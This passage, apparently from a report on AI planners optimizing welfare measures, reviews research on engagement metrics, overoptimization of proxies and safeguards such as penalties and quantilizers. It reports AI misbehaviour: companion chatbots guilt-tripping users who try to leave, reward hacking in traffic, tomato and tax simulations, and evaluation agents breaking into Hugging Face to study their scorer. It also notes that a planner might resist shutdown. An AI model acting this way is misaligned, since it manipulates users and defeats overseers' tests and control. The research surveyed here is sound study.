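Only the reflective side's gains count as welfare. It wants $1/(1-q)$ items on average, and the user then sits through another $p/(1-p)$ because of the impulsive side. A visit is therefore worth

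$$\frac{\bar v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

Let $\bar v=1.5$, $W=1$ and $q=0.9$, and suppose the platform makes its content steadily more gripping:

| Chance that an item hooks the user | Items per visit | Value of a visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 5 |
| 50% | 11 | 4 |
| 80% | 14 | 1 |
| 85% | none | none |

Engagement rises by 40 per cent while welfare falls by 80 per cent. In the last row, a visit would have negative value for the user, who foresees this and deletes the app. The platform cannot predict the deletion from its engagement figures.

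A platform could also reach 14 items by making content that people want more of, with $p$ at zero and $q$ at about 0.93. A visit would then be worth 7 rather than 1, and no amount of data on session length can distinguish the two cases. For Kleinberg and colleagues, whether engagement is a bad sign therefore depends on what kind of content the platform is adding, and finding that out takes other information, such as surveys.

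### Adding wellbeing to the ranking

Some platforms have tried that. *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics* (Stray, 2020) describes how Facebook set out in 2017 and 2018 to promote "meaningful social interactions", after research suggested that talking to friends online is better for people than scrolling. Facebook asked a panel of thousands of users what they had found meaningful, trained a model to predict their answers, and used its predictions in ranking. A related change to its video product cut time on Facebook by an estimated 50 million hours a day, or about 5 per cent. YouTube, which had been pursuing a billion hours of daily viewing, also suppressed clickbait and added measures of user satisfaction. Its engagement fell at first but recovered within months.

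Giving up 5 per cent of usage suggests Facebook was serious. But Stray found no public evaluation of whether anyone was better off, and the company had only indirect evidence, since it used predicted interactions as a proxy for meaningful ones and meaningful ones as a proxy for wellbeing. The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (2021) reported on internal documents in which staff warned that the new ranking rewarded outrage. The ranking gave a substantial comment many times the weight of a like, and people comment at length when they are furious. Publishers and political parties adjusted what they posted in response.

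### Companion chatbots

Chatbots designed as friends or partners raise the same issue more strongly, because they can respond to each user's attempt to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas and colleagues (2025) examined 1,200 farewells on six popular apps. In about four in ten, the chatbot replied with a tactic such as making the user feel guilty or hinting that they were about to miss something. In experiments, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment, yet a measure of engagement would have scored the manipulative versions far higher.

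Longer trials find a similar but less dramatic gap. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025), 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks and were randomly assigned to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. At the end, those who had used it most were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But the amount of use was not assigned, so lonely people may simply have talked to it more.

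Kirk and colleagues avoided part of this problem in *Neural Steering Vectors Reveal Dose and Exposure-Dependent Impacts of Human-AI Relationships* (2025) by varying how strongly a model sought a relationship with the user. Across trials with 3,532 people, the relationship-seeking versions became less appealing over time, while signs of attachment and the intention to seek AI companionship grew. A month of use brought no detectable benefit to psychological or social health. This isn't evidence of harm, but a planner that treated the growing demand as a gain in welfare would have been wrong.

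### When a planner changes what people want

The discussion so far has treated preferences as fixed but hard to infer. A planner that acts for years will also change them. If its objective is to satisfy preferences, it has an incentive to steer people towards wanting what is easy to supply, as in Parfit's drug example.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this with a standard model of sequential decisions, except that a person's way of scoring outcomes can change and the system can influence the change. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He hates this at first and scores it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores it +100. If each step counts by the preferences Bob has at the time, three steps of conspiracy theories give −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, which is more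 than leaving him alone would give. A system that maximizes this total would therefore show Bob the theories, even if nothing else in its objective favored them.

The obvious remedy, using the preferences Bob started with, has two problems. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when he first uses the system, it will work to keep him one and talk him out of any doubts. The system can also still change people. In another example, adapted from Parfit, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. A system that optimizes for his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, even though he is miserable.

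Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of which preferences should count, and find something wrong with all of them:

| Preferences that count | Objection |
|---|---|
| Those people have at each moment | It pays to turn people into ones who are easier to please |
| Those they have at the end | The planner gets credit for anything it can bring people to endorse |
| Those they had at the start | People can't learn or change their minds, and may end up like Derek |
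| Those they would have developed without the planner | It ignores improvements the planner could help with, and Derek's case remains |
| Current ones, if the planner leaves their development unchanged | Hardly any policy may qualify |
| Current ones, looking only one step ahead | Quick tricks such as clickbait still pay, and the planner can't plan |
| Those that are correct, or that people would hold on reflection | Someone has to decide which those are |
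| All of them, so that every version of the person must prefer the policy to inaction | Inaction may be the only option left |

Training chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers is close to the second row, which is one way to explain why it produces flattery. Philosophers tend to like the seventh row, which would rule out Bob's conversion if reflection includes having accurate information. But a planner would have to predict what people would want after reflection they have never done. Nobody can check that prediction against a choice, so the objective loses most of what made choices attractive.

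The last row applies Bernheim and Rangel's rule to a person at different times instead of in different settings, and it gives no answer for the same reason. It also needs a definition of inaction, which is awkward for a government. A planner that already sets the budget can't do nothing, because repeating last year's budget is also a policy.

A planner can sometimes be right to change people's preferences. Jonas Eliasson's *The Stockholm Congestion Charges* (2014) reports that before a trial began in 2006, only about a third of residents supported charging cars to enter the city. Just over half voted for the charge that September, and by the end of 2007 about two-thirds supported it. Counting only initial preferences would have blocked a policy that most people came to like. The structure resembles Bob's case, since people opposed something, experienced it, and then supported it. Carroll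 and colleagues argue more generally that the mathematical structure of a case may not reveal whether the influence was legitimate.

The way Stockholm ran the trial does help, though. The city switched the charge off at the end of July, so residents had lived both with and without it when they voted, and they could have rejected it. Bob never gets a comparable chance to choose, because the system that changed him is still choosing what he sees. A planner that also ran the city's news feeds could hold the same trial and vote, but the result would be much weaker evidence.

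## Testing an objective before use

Stockholm tried out its congestion charge before residents voted on it. A government can't easily do the same with a planner's objective, because some of the damage from a trial might be permanent. But it can first let an AI system optimize the objective in a simulation and observe what happens to the simulated people's lives.

The test needs a *held-out measure*, which is an indicator of welfare that is left out of the objective and used only to check it. For example, a ministry considering GDP as an objective could tell a planner to raise GDP in a simulated economy and hold out the residents' health and free time. The ministry would record all three measures after the planner has searched a little, and again after it has searched harder. As long as all three improve, the objective has passed at that level of optimization pressure. If GDP keeps rising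 while health falls, overoptimization may have begun.

### Searching through n options

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) set the pattern for this kind of test. The study measured how far a chatbot can optimize a reward model before its answers get worse. Having people judge enough answers would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced them with a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used this model to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels. They used the smaller models as proxies.

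They applied optimization pressure with reinforcement learning and with a simpler method, best-of-$n$ sampling. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the chatbot writes $n$ answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. A planner that drafts $n$ policies and recommends the one that scores highest works the same way.

As $n$ grows, the winning answers move further from what the chatbot would ordinarily write, and this distance has an exact formula. Rank every answer the chatbot might write by its proxy score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Picking the best of $n$ makes an answer at rank $u$ more likely by a factor of $nu^{n-1}$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average logarithm of this factor among the winning answers, which comes to

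$$K = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The unit is the nat, which is like the bit but uses the natural logarithm. Best of 4 is 0.6 nats, best of 1,000 is 5.9 and best of 60,000 is 10.0. Each additional nat requires almost three times as many answers, so best-of-$n$ is suitable only for small amounts of optimization pressure. In the settings OpenAI had studied by then, such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before true quality began to fall.

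OpenAI also describes a shortcut that makes the test cheap. Someone who has scored a batch of options once on both measures can work out the average result of best-of-$n$ for every $n$ up to the size of the batch, by considering every possible subset of $n$ options. Suppose a planner has drafted four policies. In order of proxy score, from worst to best, their true effects on welfare are 1, 2, 4 and 3. There are six possible pairs. The third policy wins two of them, the fourth wins three and the second wins one, so the average effect of the winner is $(2 + 8 + 9)/6$, or about 3.17. The same calculation for the other sizes gives a full curve:

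| Policies drafted | Average true effect of the winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 3.17 |
| 3 | 3.25 |
| 4 | 3.00 |

Nobody would trust a curve from four policies, but the method works equally well with ten thousand.

### The shape of the curve

With $d$ as the square root of $K$, Gao and colleagues found that the true score under best-of-$n$ closely follows

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d).$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ how strongly the curve bends down. The slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the peak is at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, where the gain is $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. At twice that value of $d$ the whole gain has gone. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the peak comes at 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 options:

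| Options searched | Distance in nats | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 |
| 10 million | 15.1 | 0.86 |

A tester who stopped at 1,000 options in this example would have seen only improvement. The decline is also gentle, so someone who searched ten million options would still end up nearly as well off as someone who searched ten.

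Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results only up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it predicted the results well when they extended the experiment to $n = 60{,}000$. For reinforcement learning, the curve $R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$ fitted better. It peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

Reinforcement learning moved the chatbot much further from its starting policy than best-of-$n$ did for the same improvement or deterioration. So if a ministry's best-of-$n$ test shows welfare peaking at 6 nats, the ministry can't use 6 nats as the limit for a planner trained by reinforcement learning. Some changes in behaviour increase the distance without affecting either score, while a small, well-aimed change can affect the scores a lot. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted true quality against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

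Larger proxies and more data both helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance at predicting the large model's choices. A chatbot with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because it started from better answers, but both peaked at almost the same distance.

Regressional Goodhart could explain part of the gap between proxy and true scores, but Gao and colleagues attributed the fall in the true score mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy might learn to reward length and continue to do so after it stopped helping. They didn't expect their experiments to capture adversarial Goodhart, because their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy on purpose. They warned that the curves might no longer hold once models could.

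### What later work found

Some training methods adjust a chatbot directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve fits these methods too, with half the error of a quadratic. The paper measured true quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the chatbot's answers. Correcting the objective for one well-known flaw, its preference for long answers, did not stop the overoptimization and may have made it worse. Repairing a welfare measure one known loophole at a time may fail in the same way.

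Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, each possible answer has a true quality drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the system learns about quality only from $M$ comparisons between pairs of answers. If a share $p$ of all answers is relevant to a given question, the expected gain is at most

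$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Once $K$ exceeds $\log(1+2pM)$, the data can't support any further gain, so further optimization can only exploit errors. The safe distance therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and ten times as many comparisons add about 2.3 nats.

The experiments fit this well. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the true scores, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. With the smallest proxy, the highest true score followed the square root of $\log M$ almost exactly ($R^2$ of 0.992). $\log M$ itself fit nearly as well (0.990), so the two are hard to tell apart for that proxy, but both fit far better than a straight line (0.571). If the gain is proportional to the square root of $\log M$, increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, raises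 it by only about 40 per cent.

If something similar holds for welfare measures, that is a problem for planners, because there is little data about whole societies. Observing 200 countries every year for 30 years gives 6,000 observations, many of them nearly identical to the previous year's. But the model assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of the others, so a planner that understands why one kind of policy works could learn more from each observation than the formula allows.

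### Nine proxies for traffic, disease and games

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran the test on tasks closer to public policy. They used simulators of road traffic, a pandemic and a diabetic patient's blood sugar, plus an Atari game in which a plane flies over a river. For each one, they defined a true reward and at least one plausible but flawed proxy, then trained systems on the proxy and scored them on the true reward. To increase optimization pressure, they mainly used larger neural networks, raising the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

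| Simulator | Flaw in the proxy | Does the true reward fall? | Is the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | No | – |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Counts speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Penalizes illness too little | No | – |
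| Pandemic | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Blood sugar | Uses health risk instead of the patient's costs | Yes | No |
| Atari | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | – |
| Atari | Penalizes shooting | No | – |

In the average-speed task, the system controls self-driving cars that join a highway full of human drivers. With small networks, the cars merged and slowed the others slightly. With larger networks, they stopped on the ramp and never merged. Suppose there are 20 cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If merging slows everyone to 90 kilometres an hour, the average speed is 90. If the car on the ramp stays there and the others drive at 100, the average is about 95, even though the passenger in the stopped car never arrives.

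In the pandemic task, the system sees daily test results for a simulated population based on Austin, Texas, and can tighten, loosen or keep the current restrictions. The proxy covers health and the economy but omits the political cost. Systems with larger networks imposed restrictions much earlier, before hospitals showed any strain, and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this policy as a failure because people may rebel against rules whose purpose they can't see. That concern is reasonable, but a tester who gave political cost less weight in the true reward would have called the same policy a success.

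Whether the blood-sugar result is a failure also depends on whose point of view defines the true objective. The larger networks reduced the patient's risk of a dangerous episode by giving more insulin. At about 32 cents a unit for insulin and 1,350 dollars for an emergency visit, the extra insulin cost more than it saved, which is a failure only for a patient who would choose the cheapest plan.

Some of the thresholds were at very small network sizes. For the average-speed proxy, the network that Pan and colleagues chose as an example of acceptable behaviour had a single hidden layer of four units. Of the 23 networks trained on that proxy that they could clearly classify, seven were problematic. For the pandemic proxy, six of 13 were. The threshold depends on the task, so these numbers don't carry over to other systems, but they show that even an unsophisticated system can find a harmful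 shortcut if the shortcut is simple enough.

Sudden failures are a more serious problem for a tester than the gradual ones in Gao's curves, where the tester can watch the gains shrink and stop in time. In four of Pan's cases, results at lower capability gave little warning, so a test with a weak planner can't show that an objective is safe for a stronger one. The tester has to use a system at least as capable as the one the government intends to run, and preferably more capable.

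The kind of optimization pressure also matters. One of the Atari proxies gave smooth movement too little weight, which did no harm as the networks grew. But when Pan and colleagues trained a system on it for longer, the true reward rose at first and then fell. A test that only increases network size can therefore miss a failure that appears with longer training.

In most of the tasks, the proxy and the true reward had a clear positive correlation, even among the runs of the fully trained systems. Average speed was the only proxy with a negative correlation. Several of the fully trained systems still did badly on the true reward, so the 0.98 correlation between GDP and Jones and Klenow's welfare measure is no substitute for this kind of test.

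A later study, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), reports the same traffic result: optimizing average speed led the self-driving cars to block the ramp. In another of the study's tasks, watering tomatoes, the system can reach a sprinkler that makes dry tomatoes look watered. A tester would miss this small-scale measurement tampering if the held-out measure also depended on how the tomatoes look.

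### The AI Economist

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known simulation of an AI planner that sets income tax. Four agents gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for coins. The most skilled agent earns about 22 coins for a house and the least skilled about 11. Through reinforcement learning, all four learn to earn more while working less. The planner sets the tax rate for each income bracket at the start of each of ten tax periods, and the revenue goes back to the agents in equal shares.

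The planner's objective was equality multiplied by productivity, where productivity is the total number of coins and

$$\text{equality} = 1 - \text{Gini}\times\frac{N}{N-1}$$

for $N$ agents. If four agents have 10, 20, 30 and 40 coins, equality is 0.67 and the score is 67. If they have 20 each, the score is 80, even though there are 20 fewer coins in total.

Zheng and colleagues compared the planner with a tax schedule based on the economist Emmanuel Saez's formula, which derives rates from the distribution of incomes and how strongly people's earnings respond to tax. The planner scored 16 per cent higher.

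Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) tested economies of four and ten agents on several maps in the published version of *The AI Economist*. They also trained planners on a second objective, the agents' average utility with extra weight for those on low incomes. With four agents, the planner beat the Saez schedule by 12 per cent on equality times productivity and by 8 per cent on the utility objective. With ten agents, the gains were 8.6 and 2 per cent. In a simpler economy where theory gives the best tax rates, the planner found almost the same rates as Saez, which suggests that the training method works.

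The agents also learned to game the taxes. The planner in the main four-agent economy charged its highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins, and lower rates just above that range. Suppose the rates are 60 per cent within the range and 10 per cent on all other income. An agent who earns 160 coins in each of two years pays 153 in total, but one who earns 320 in one year and nothing in the other pays 92.5. High earners learned to shift their income this way, but not under a schedule modelled on US federal taxes, where rates rise with income. The planner's taxes performed better overall despite the gaming.

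Simulating a policy before trying it is also useful because it can reveal side effects. In this simulation, raising the tax rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins made the two least skilled agents poorer, although they never earned that much. The most skilled agent responded by buying less wood and stone, and the others earned part of their income by selling those materials.

But these headline gains are all in equality times productivity, the objective the planner was trained to raise, so they show that it optimizes well but not that the objective is worth optimizing. The objective ignores effort, so if every agent worked twice as long and earned twice as much, the score would double, however much they disliked the extra work.

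The 2020 paper comes closer to a held-out test, in an experiment with people who earned real money on Amazon's task platform. Zheng and colleagues scored a tax policy trained on equality times productivity both on that measure and on utility weighted towards low incomes, which does count labour. The policy did better than the Saez schedule on the second measure but only roughly matched it on the first, so most of the 16 per cent lead it had in the simulation disappeared with real people.

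The simulator already records everything a fuller test would need. A tester could train the planner on equality times productivity for longer and longer and see whether the agents' utility starts to fall.

*LLM Economist* (Karten et al., 2025) replaced the learning agents with language models. Up to 100 of them played workers with backgrounds drawn from US census data and decided how much to work, while another acted as the planner and proposed tax rates. The planner again improved on the Saez schedule, but social welfare was both its goal and the standard for judging it. More realistic workers improve the test of a tax policy, but the simulation still doesn't test whether the definition of welfare is sound.

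### Language models as mayors

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, gave language models a more direct kind of power over others. Each model plays the mayor of a small town and hands out paid tasks to 12 residents, who are smaller language models of varying ability. The mayor's instructions are to be fair and efficient. After every task, the mayor sees the town's return on investment (correct answers relative to computing costs) and the Gini index of how the tasks have been shared out. The final score is

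$$(1-\text{Gini})\times\text{return on investment}.$$

Shi and colleagues tested 20 models, and the best scored 30.13. A simple rule scored 36.46 by giving each task to the resident who had received the fewest so far and breaking ties in favor of the one with the better return. Picking residents at random scored 27.63, better than 15 of the models. GPT-5, then one of the highest-rated chatbots, came last with 17.97. The weaker models may have scored low partly because they relied too much on residents' initial test results and too little on how they performed on the tasks.

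These models are now out of date, and newer ones might do much better. It would be a mistake, though, to read a higher score as better judgement about welfare. The mayors saw both parts of the score throughout, so the benchmark mostly measures how well they can raise two numbers at once. (Their instructions didn't include the formula, so some may have lost points by weighing fairness and efficiency differently.)

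The score itself looks doubtful. A rule that favoured the most efficient residents scored 31.24, more than any of the language models, with a fairness of only 0.25. A town would have the same fairness if three of its 12 residents shared all the work equally and the other nine got none. Most people would prefer several of the lower-scoring towns. The benchmark also equates a resident's welfare with the number of tasks it receives, so the resident with the most work would count as the best off, even if exhausted.

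The results also changed with the wording of the instructions. When Shi and colleagues threatened ten of the models with penalties for inequality, fairness rose by an average of 0.08 and the return on investment fell by about 6 points. Models tended to be less fair when they had to explain themselves more briefly. A test of a planner therefore applies only to the instructions used in the test, and if an official later rewrites them, the system is partly untested.

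### Systems that study the scorer

The test is reliable only if the planner tries to raise the proxy inside the simulation and does not interfere with the test. Gao and colleagues could reasonably assume this in 2022, but the assumption is much less safe now.

Cheating by AI models has already made it harder to measure what they can do. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In June 2026, METR published time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under three different ways of counting cheating, but did not consider the figures robust.

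Suppose a planner being tested on a welfare objective raises the life satisfaction score in a simulation by rewriting the simulated survey. Counting the run as a success would overstate how well the planner improves lives, while discarding it would hide the fact that the planner tampers with surveys when it can. It would be best to report such runs separately, as a finding about the objective and the system together.

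A month later, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to get the answers.

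This was a single incident, and the evaluation was about hacking, so these agents had more reason than a tax planner to try breaking into systems. But a planner that learns how its scorer works could raise both the proxy and the held-out measure without helping anyone. The tester therefore has to keep the held-out measure where the planner can't read or change it, and shouldn't describe it in the planner's instructions.

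### What a simulated society leaves out

A simulator includes only the goods its designers modelled. If they left out trust between neighbours, the simulation can't show a planner destroying it, and no held-out measure will record the loss. The 6-billion-parameter scoring model used by Gao and colleagues was also only a model of human preferences, and they point out that their results leave out any gap between its scores and what people want. For a welfare measure, that gap may be larger than the one between the objective and the held-out measure.

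Simulated people also respond only in the ways their designers allowed. Zheng's agents can move income from one year to another, but they can't hide it from the planner, emigrate, or vote the planner out. Zheng and colleagues argue that their method escapes the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's objection that relationships in past data break down when a new policy changes people's behaviour. This is partly right, because their agents do adapt to every new tax schedule, but a response that the simulator leaves out might be the one that matters most with real taxes. Zheng and colleagues say their conclusions are not meant for real economies.

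A simulator can also contain shortcuts that don't exist in reality. Some of Pan's Atari systems found a bug that froze the plane at the start of a level, where it could survive without shooting. If a planner that maximizes GDP finds a similar bug, the tester learns something about the software but very little about GDP as an objective.

A tester should look at how a planner failed before drawing a conclusion. If it wrecked the simulated residents' health by making them work 75 hours a week, a real government could do the same, and the ministry has a strong reason to reject or limit the objective. A pass is weaker evidence, because it means only that the planner found no harmful strategy among those the simulator's designers thought to include.

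## Limiting how hard the system optimizes

A ministry whose objective passes a simulation still has good reason to limit how hard the planner pursues it. The ministry can't determine from Goldilocks' law how much pressure is safe. Researchers have proposed practical limits, which differ mainly in what officials need to know to set them.

### Stopping early

The simplest limit is to stop while the measure is still rising. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when to stop. They trained systems on small artificial tasks, such as crossing a grid without falling off a cliff, using proxies that differed from the true reward by varying amounts. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as the proxy was optimized harder.

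They explain this geometrically, describing a policy by how often it leads to each action in each situation, which makes it a point in a space with many dimensions. The proxy and the true reward are directions in that space, with an angle $\theta$ between them. At first, optimization moves the policy straight in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if $\theta$ is less than 90 degrees. Once the policy reaches the edge of the set of possible policies, it has to move along that edge, which can lower the true reward.

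A designer who knows that the angle is at most $\theta$ should stop the system as soon as

$$\frac{\text{rise in the proxy}}{\text{change in policy}} < \sin\theta\times(\text{the rate when moving straight towards the proxy}).$$

For an angle of 30 degrees, that means stopping once the proxy rises at less than half its initial rate. Optimizing further would worsen results on at least one goal within the permitted angle.

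The same geometry applies to Neth's example with two goods, where the proxy is $x$ and welfare is $x+y$. The angle between them is 45 degrees, so the planner should stop when the proxy's rate of increase falls below 0.71 of its initial value. From (3, 3), the planner uses up the spare resources and reaches about (3.58, 3). It stops there, with welfare at its peak of 6.58, because going further would raise the proxy at only 0.55 of the initial rate. If officials wrongly believed that the angle was at most 10 degrees, the planner would continue to about (4.09, 1.58), where welfare is 5.67, below its starting value of 6.

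The rule prevented the fall in every one of Karwowski's experiments, but on average it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the task. It is deliberately pessimistic and stops when any possible goal would suffer, even if most would still gain. If the true angle is larger than the designer assumed, the result can be as bad as with no rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements, but there seems to be no published estimate for GDP or life satisfaction.

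Neth considers a version that requires knowing only whether welfare is rising or falling. Officials run the planner until welfare starts to fall, switch it off, build a better measure and start again. He thinks this is plausible for public policy, though it isn't guaranteed to work, since welfare could start falling on the first day. The direction of welfare is also hard to establish. Harm may appear years after the policy that caused it, and a flood or a hostile neighbour can lower welfare while the planner is doing good. A government may also have legal or institutional reasons to keep going after the measure has failed. The approach also depends on the planner letting officials switch it off, which Neth grants might not happen.

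### Staying close to existing policy

Officials can penalize the planner for departing from what the government already does, instead of stopping it at some point. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) start from the premise that a designer pictures ordinary behaviour and picks a measure that, under that behaviour, correlates with what she wants. With human drivers, for example, a higher average speed usually means a shorter commute.

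They call a proxy $r$-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is $r>0$ under some base policy, which for a planner would be current policy. By their definition, reward hacking occurs when a system that optimizes the proxy achieves less true reward than the base policy. This gives a ministry a sensible test for failure, which is whether people are worse off than they would have been under current policy.

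They then prove a lower limit on what the planner achieves:

$$\text{welfare gain}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

Both gains are in standard deviations under current policy. $\chi^2$ (chi-squared) measures the departure from current policy. It is based on the ratio of how often each thing happens under the new policy to how often it happens under the current one. $\chi^2$ is the average of this ratio over everything that happens under the new policy, minus one. The resulting method maximizes the proxy minus a penalty proportional to the square root of $\chi^2$, and the penalty is smaller when the correlation is higher.

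Suppose a government runs thousands of local programmes, their proxy scores follow a normal distribution, and the planner replaces them all with copies of the best half, tenth or hundredth. The theorem then guarantees these welfare gains, in standard deviations:

| Correlation under current policy | Best half | Best tenth | Best hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | none | none | none |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.50 | none |
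| 0.98 | 0.61 | 1.18 | 0.70 |

Welfare might still rise in the cells marked "none", but the theorem doesn't promise it. Even with a correlation of 0.98, selecting the best hundredth has a weaker guarantee than selecting the best tenth. (GDP's correlation of 0.98 with Jones and Klenow's measure doesn't put it in the last row, because the theorem needs the correlation across the outcomes of one government's current policy.)

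The usual penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare the system's actions with those of the old policy. Laidlaw and colleagues propose a different divergence, and they compare the situations that the two policies lead to as well as the actions, because small changes in action can add up to a very different situation. For example, if a planner cuts a clinic's budget by 1 per cent a month, the budget is 70 per cent lower after ten years.

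The change to $\chi^2$ matters because $\chi^2$ penalizes rare, extreme departures much more heavily than the usual Kullback–Leibler divergence. Kwa and colleagues had shown that the usual penalty can fail when the score is heavy-tailed. Suppose a score above 1,000 occurs once in a billion outcomes under current policy, and the planner makes it occur once in 200. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is only about 0.07 nats, but $\chi^2$ is about 25,000.

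Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty on several of the tasks that Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt had used, and on a chatbot. The table gives the true reward (higher is better), with the better version of their penalty where they tried more than one:

| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, usual penalty | Proxy, $\chi^2$ penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
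| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.68 | −2.65 |
| Blood sugar (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

(In their version of the blood-sugar task, the patient's health is the true goal and the proxy puts too much weight on cost, the reverse of Pan's.)

In every task, the systems did much worse than the base policy without a penalty and better than it with the $\chi^2$ penalty. But each figure in the penalty columns uses the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, and a ministry can't tune its planner that way because it doesn't observe welfare directly. The theory gives a formula for how strong the penalty should be, but using it requires knowing $r$.

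*MONA* (2025), a paper on preventing reward hacking over many steps, objects that distance from a safe policy has nothing to do with risk. Moving every government form online would be a large departure but mostly harmless, while deleting one line from the rules on vaccine testing would be a tiny departure but could be dangerous. This is a fair criticism of using distance to measure danger, but it doesn't refute the theorem, which is only that the proxy is less trustworthy far from current policy. It does mean that the planner will waste much of its allowance on harmless changes.

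The method also rules out anything that current policy never does, because the penalty would be infinite. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, describe an agent that can learn new behaviour from trusted mentors. It believes that its reward could drop to a huge negative value, although real rewards lie between 0 and 1. Once it is used to high rewards, it avoids untried schemes because they might trigger that drop, and it hands control to a mentor whenever its expected reward falls below a threshold. They prove that its average shortfall against the best mentor shrinks towards zero over time, and that its own optimizing won't be the first cause of any event that can be described briefly and checked by computer. Both results are about an idealized agent, and the mentors must already be safe.

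### Choosing at random among good policies

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the *quantilizer*, a different compromise between imitating people and optimizing. It takes a trusted distribution of actions, such as the budgets that experienced officials would draft, ranks the actions by expected score, and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$.

If $q$ is 1 per cent, the quantilizer is at most 100 times as likely as the officials to choose any given budget. Its expected harm is therefore at most 100 times theirs, even if the harm is of a kind nobody anticipated. If $q$ is 10 per cent, the limit is 10 times. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) adds that no other strategy with the same limit on harm gets a higher expected score.

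Suppose one in 10,000 of the officials' drafts would lead to disaster. A quantilizer that draws from the top 1 per cent has at most a 1 in 100 chance of picking a disastrous draft. A maximizer that searches a million drafts will find about 100 disastrous ones, and it will choose one of them if that draft has the highest score. But if one draft in 50 is disastrous, the quantilizer's bound is useless, because the entire top 1 per cent could be disastrous.

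Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates the guarantee in terms of the score. Let $k$ be the most by which the score overstates welfare on average across the officials' own drafts. If the score never understates welfare, then

$$\text{expected welfare}\;\ge\;\text{expected score}-\frac{k}{q}.$$

If scores average zero with a standard deviation of 0.2 points of life satisfaction, and $k$ is 0.01, drawing from the top tenth gives an expected score of 0.35 and guarantees welfare of at least 0.25. Drawing from the top hundredth raises the expected score to 0.53 but lowers the guarantee to −0.47.

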